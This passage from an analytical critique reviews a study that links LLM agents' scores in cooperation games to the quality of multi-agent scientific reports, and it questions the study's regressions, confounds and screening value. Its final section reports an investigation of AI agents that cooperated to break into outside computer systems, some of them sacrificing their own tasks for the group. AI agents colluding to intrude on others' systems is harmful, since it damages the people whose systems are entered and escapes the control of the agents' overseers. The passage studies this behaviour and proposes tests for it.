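| Group contribution and quality | 0.108 to 0.194 | −0.030 to 0.332 |
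| Group contribution and completeness | −0.342 to −0.195 | −0.578 to 0.042 |
| Team-production withdrawal and accuracy | −0.028 to −0.017 | −0.046 to 0.000 |
| Team-production withdrawal and quality | −0.176 to −0.148 | −0.221 to −0.103 |
| Team-production withdrawal and completeness | −0.254 to −0.210 | −0.325 to −0.139 |

The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, but not an extreme one. If it is right, all three public goods results are compatible with no link, while the team-production results for quality and completeness still clearly show one.

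Entering all six games in one regression creates another problem. Two of the games measure how much a model takes from the same kind of pool, with and without punishment, yet their coefficients for quality are +0.651 and −0.520. Taken literally, the first coefficient means that two models whose scores on that game are two standard deviations apart, but which are otherwise alike, would differ in quality by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Large coefficients with opposite signs are typical when a regression includes two strongly correlated variables. Kumar and colleagues instead suggest that the contrast shows how models respond to the threat of punishment. A simpler starting point would be to plot each game score against each report score, with one point per model.

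The main robustness check estimated the game scores first and then used them to predict the reports, so that the reports couldn't influence the estimated scores. The coefficients for the public goods game kept their signs, but the one for completeness shrank from −0.268 to −0.172. The check doesn't correct for repeated observations of the same model.

Ability may also explain part of the link. Kumar and colleagues controlled for tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics, but none of these measures how well a model uses tools or keeps track of a long project. Oddly, higher general knowledge scores were associated with less complete reports in their analysis. They acknowledge that an unmeasured difference in ability could drive both game play and report scores, and describe their findings as predictive rather than causal.

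One part of the study avoids this problem by comparing the same models under different prompts. Prompts that encouraged models to consider what others think and want moved their play closer to the group's best outcome by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the scientific teams, such prompts raised the completeness of reports by 0.023 but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality. This is a weak test because the change in play was small, but it offers little sign that making a model more cooperative in games improves its reports.

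### Whether the scientific teams faced a dilemma

The scientific task also lacked the conflict of interest that defines a public goods game. All the agents worked towards the same report and none had a private payoff, so an agent sacrificed nothing by using few credits and could not gain at the others' expense by using many.

The budget also rarely constrained the teams much. At the token prices in the paper, an average run cost less than the smallest budget, $0.50, for 39 of the 41 models, and about $0.20 for the median model. Larger budgets made no detectable difference to accuracy, quality or completeness. Restraint in using shared credits therefore probably doesn't explain the link between the games and the reports.

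The human evidence suggests that a test more like the game would be more likely to find a link to behaviour outside it. An experimenter could give each agent its own task and score, let all the agents draw on a shared budget with too few credits for everyone, and record how many each one takes. The game scores should then predict how many credits are taken by models that were not used to fit the regression.

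Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as a quick way to screen models before deployment. One pass through all six games takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific run. But a reliable score needs about 20 passes, which take half an hour, about as long as three scientific runs. A developer who already knows what task the team will do would probably learn more from those three runs. The games would be more useful if their scores predicted behaviour in many tasks, but the study tested only one type of work.

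### When agents cooperate against people's interests

Records of agents at work can show how they cooperate, which a final report cannot. In the scientific teams, agents mostly worked together by reading and writing shared files, and rarely sent direct messages or asked another team for more work. Models that played more cooperatively in the games did not use significantly more cooperative language with their teammates. The games may not measure some part of teamwork, or counting words may be a poor way to measure teamwork.

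Cooperation among agents can also harm people. In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that had worked together to break into outside computer systems. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that some of these agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. In a public goods game, such a sacrifice would count as a high contribution, even though the group acted against the interests of the people whose systems it entered.

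Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University quoted by i24NEWS, suggests three possible reasons for such sacrifices. The agents may have given in to pressure from others because their training made them agreeable, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. The first explanation, if correct, would affect how to interpret contributions, because an agent that contributes when others urge it to might be just as easy to persuade when the group's aim is harmful.

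The standard game can't show whether models would cooperate at outsiders' expense, because group welfare includes only the players. Suppose four players contribute all 20 of their tokens at a multiplier of 1.6, and each contributed token also takes 1 token from someone outside the group. The players gain 48 tokens in total, while the outsider loses 80. Price-fixing is similar, since sellers who cooperate to keep prices high earn more at their customers' expense. An experimenter could add such an outsider to the game and tell the players about the loss. A model that still contributed everything would be harming the outsider more than it helped its group.
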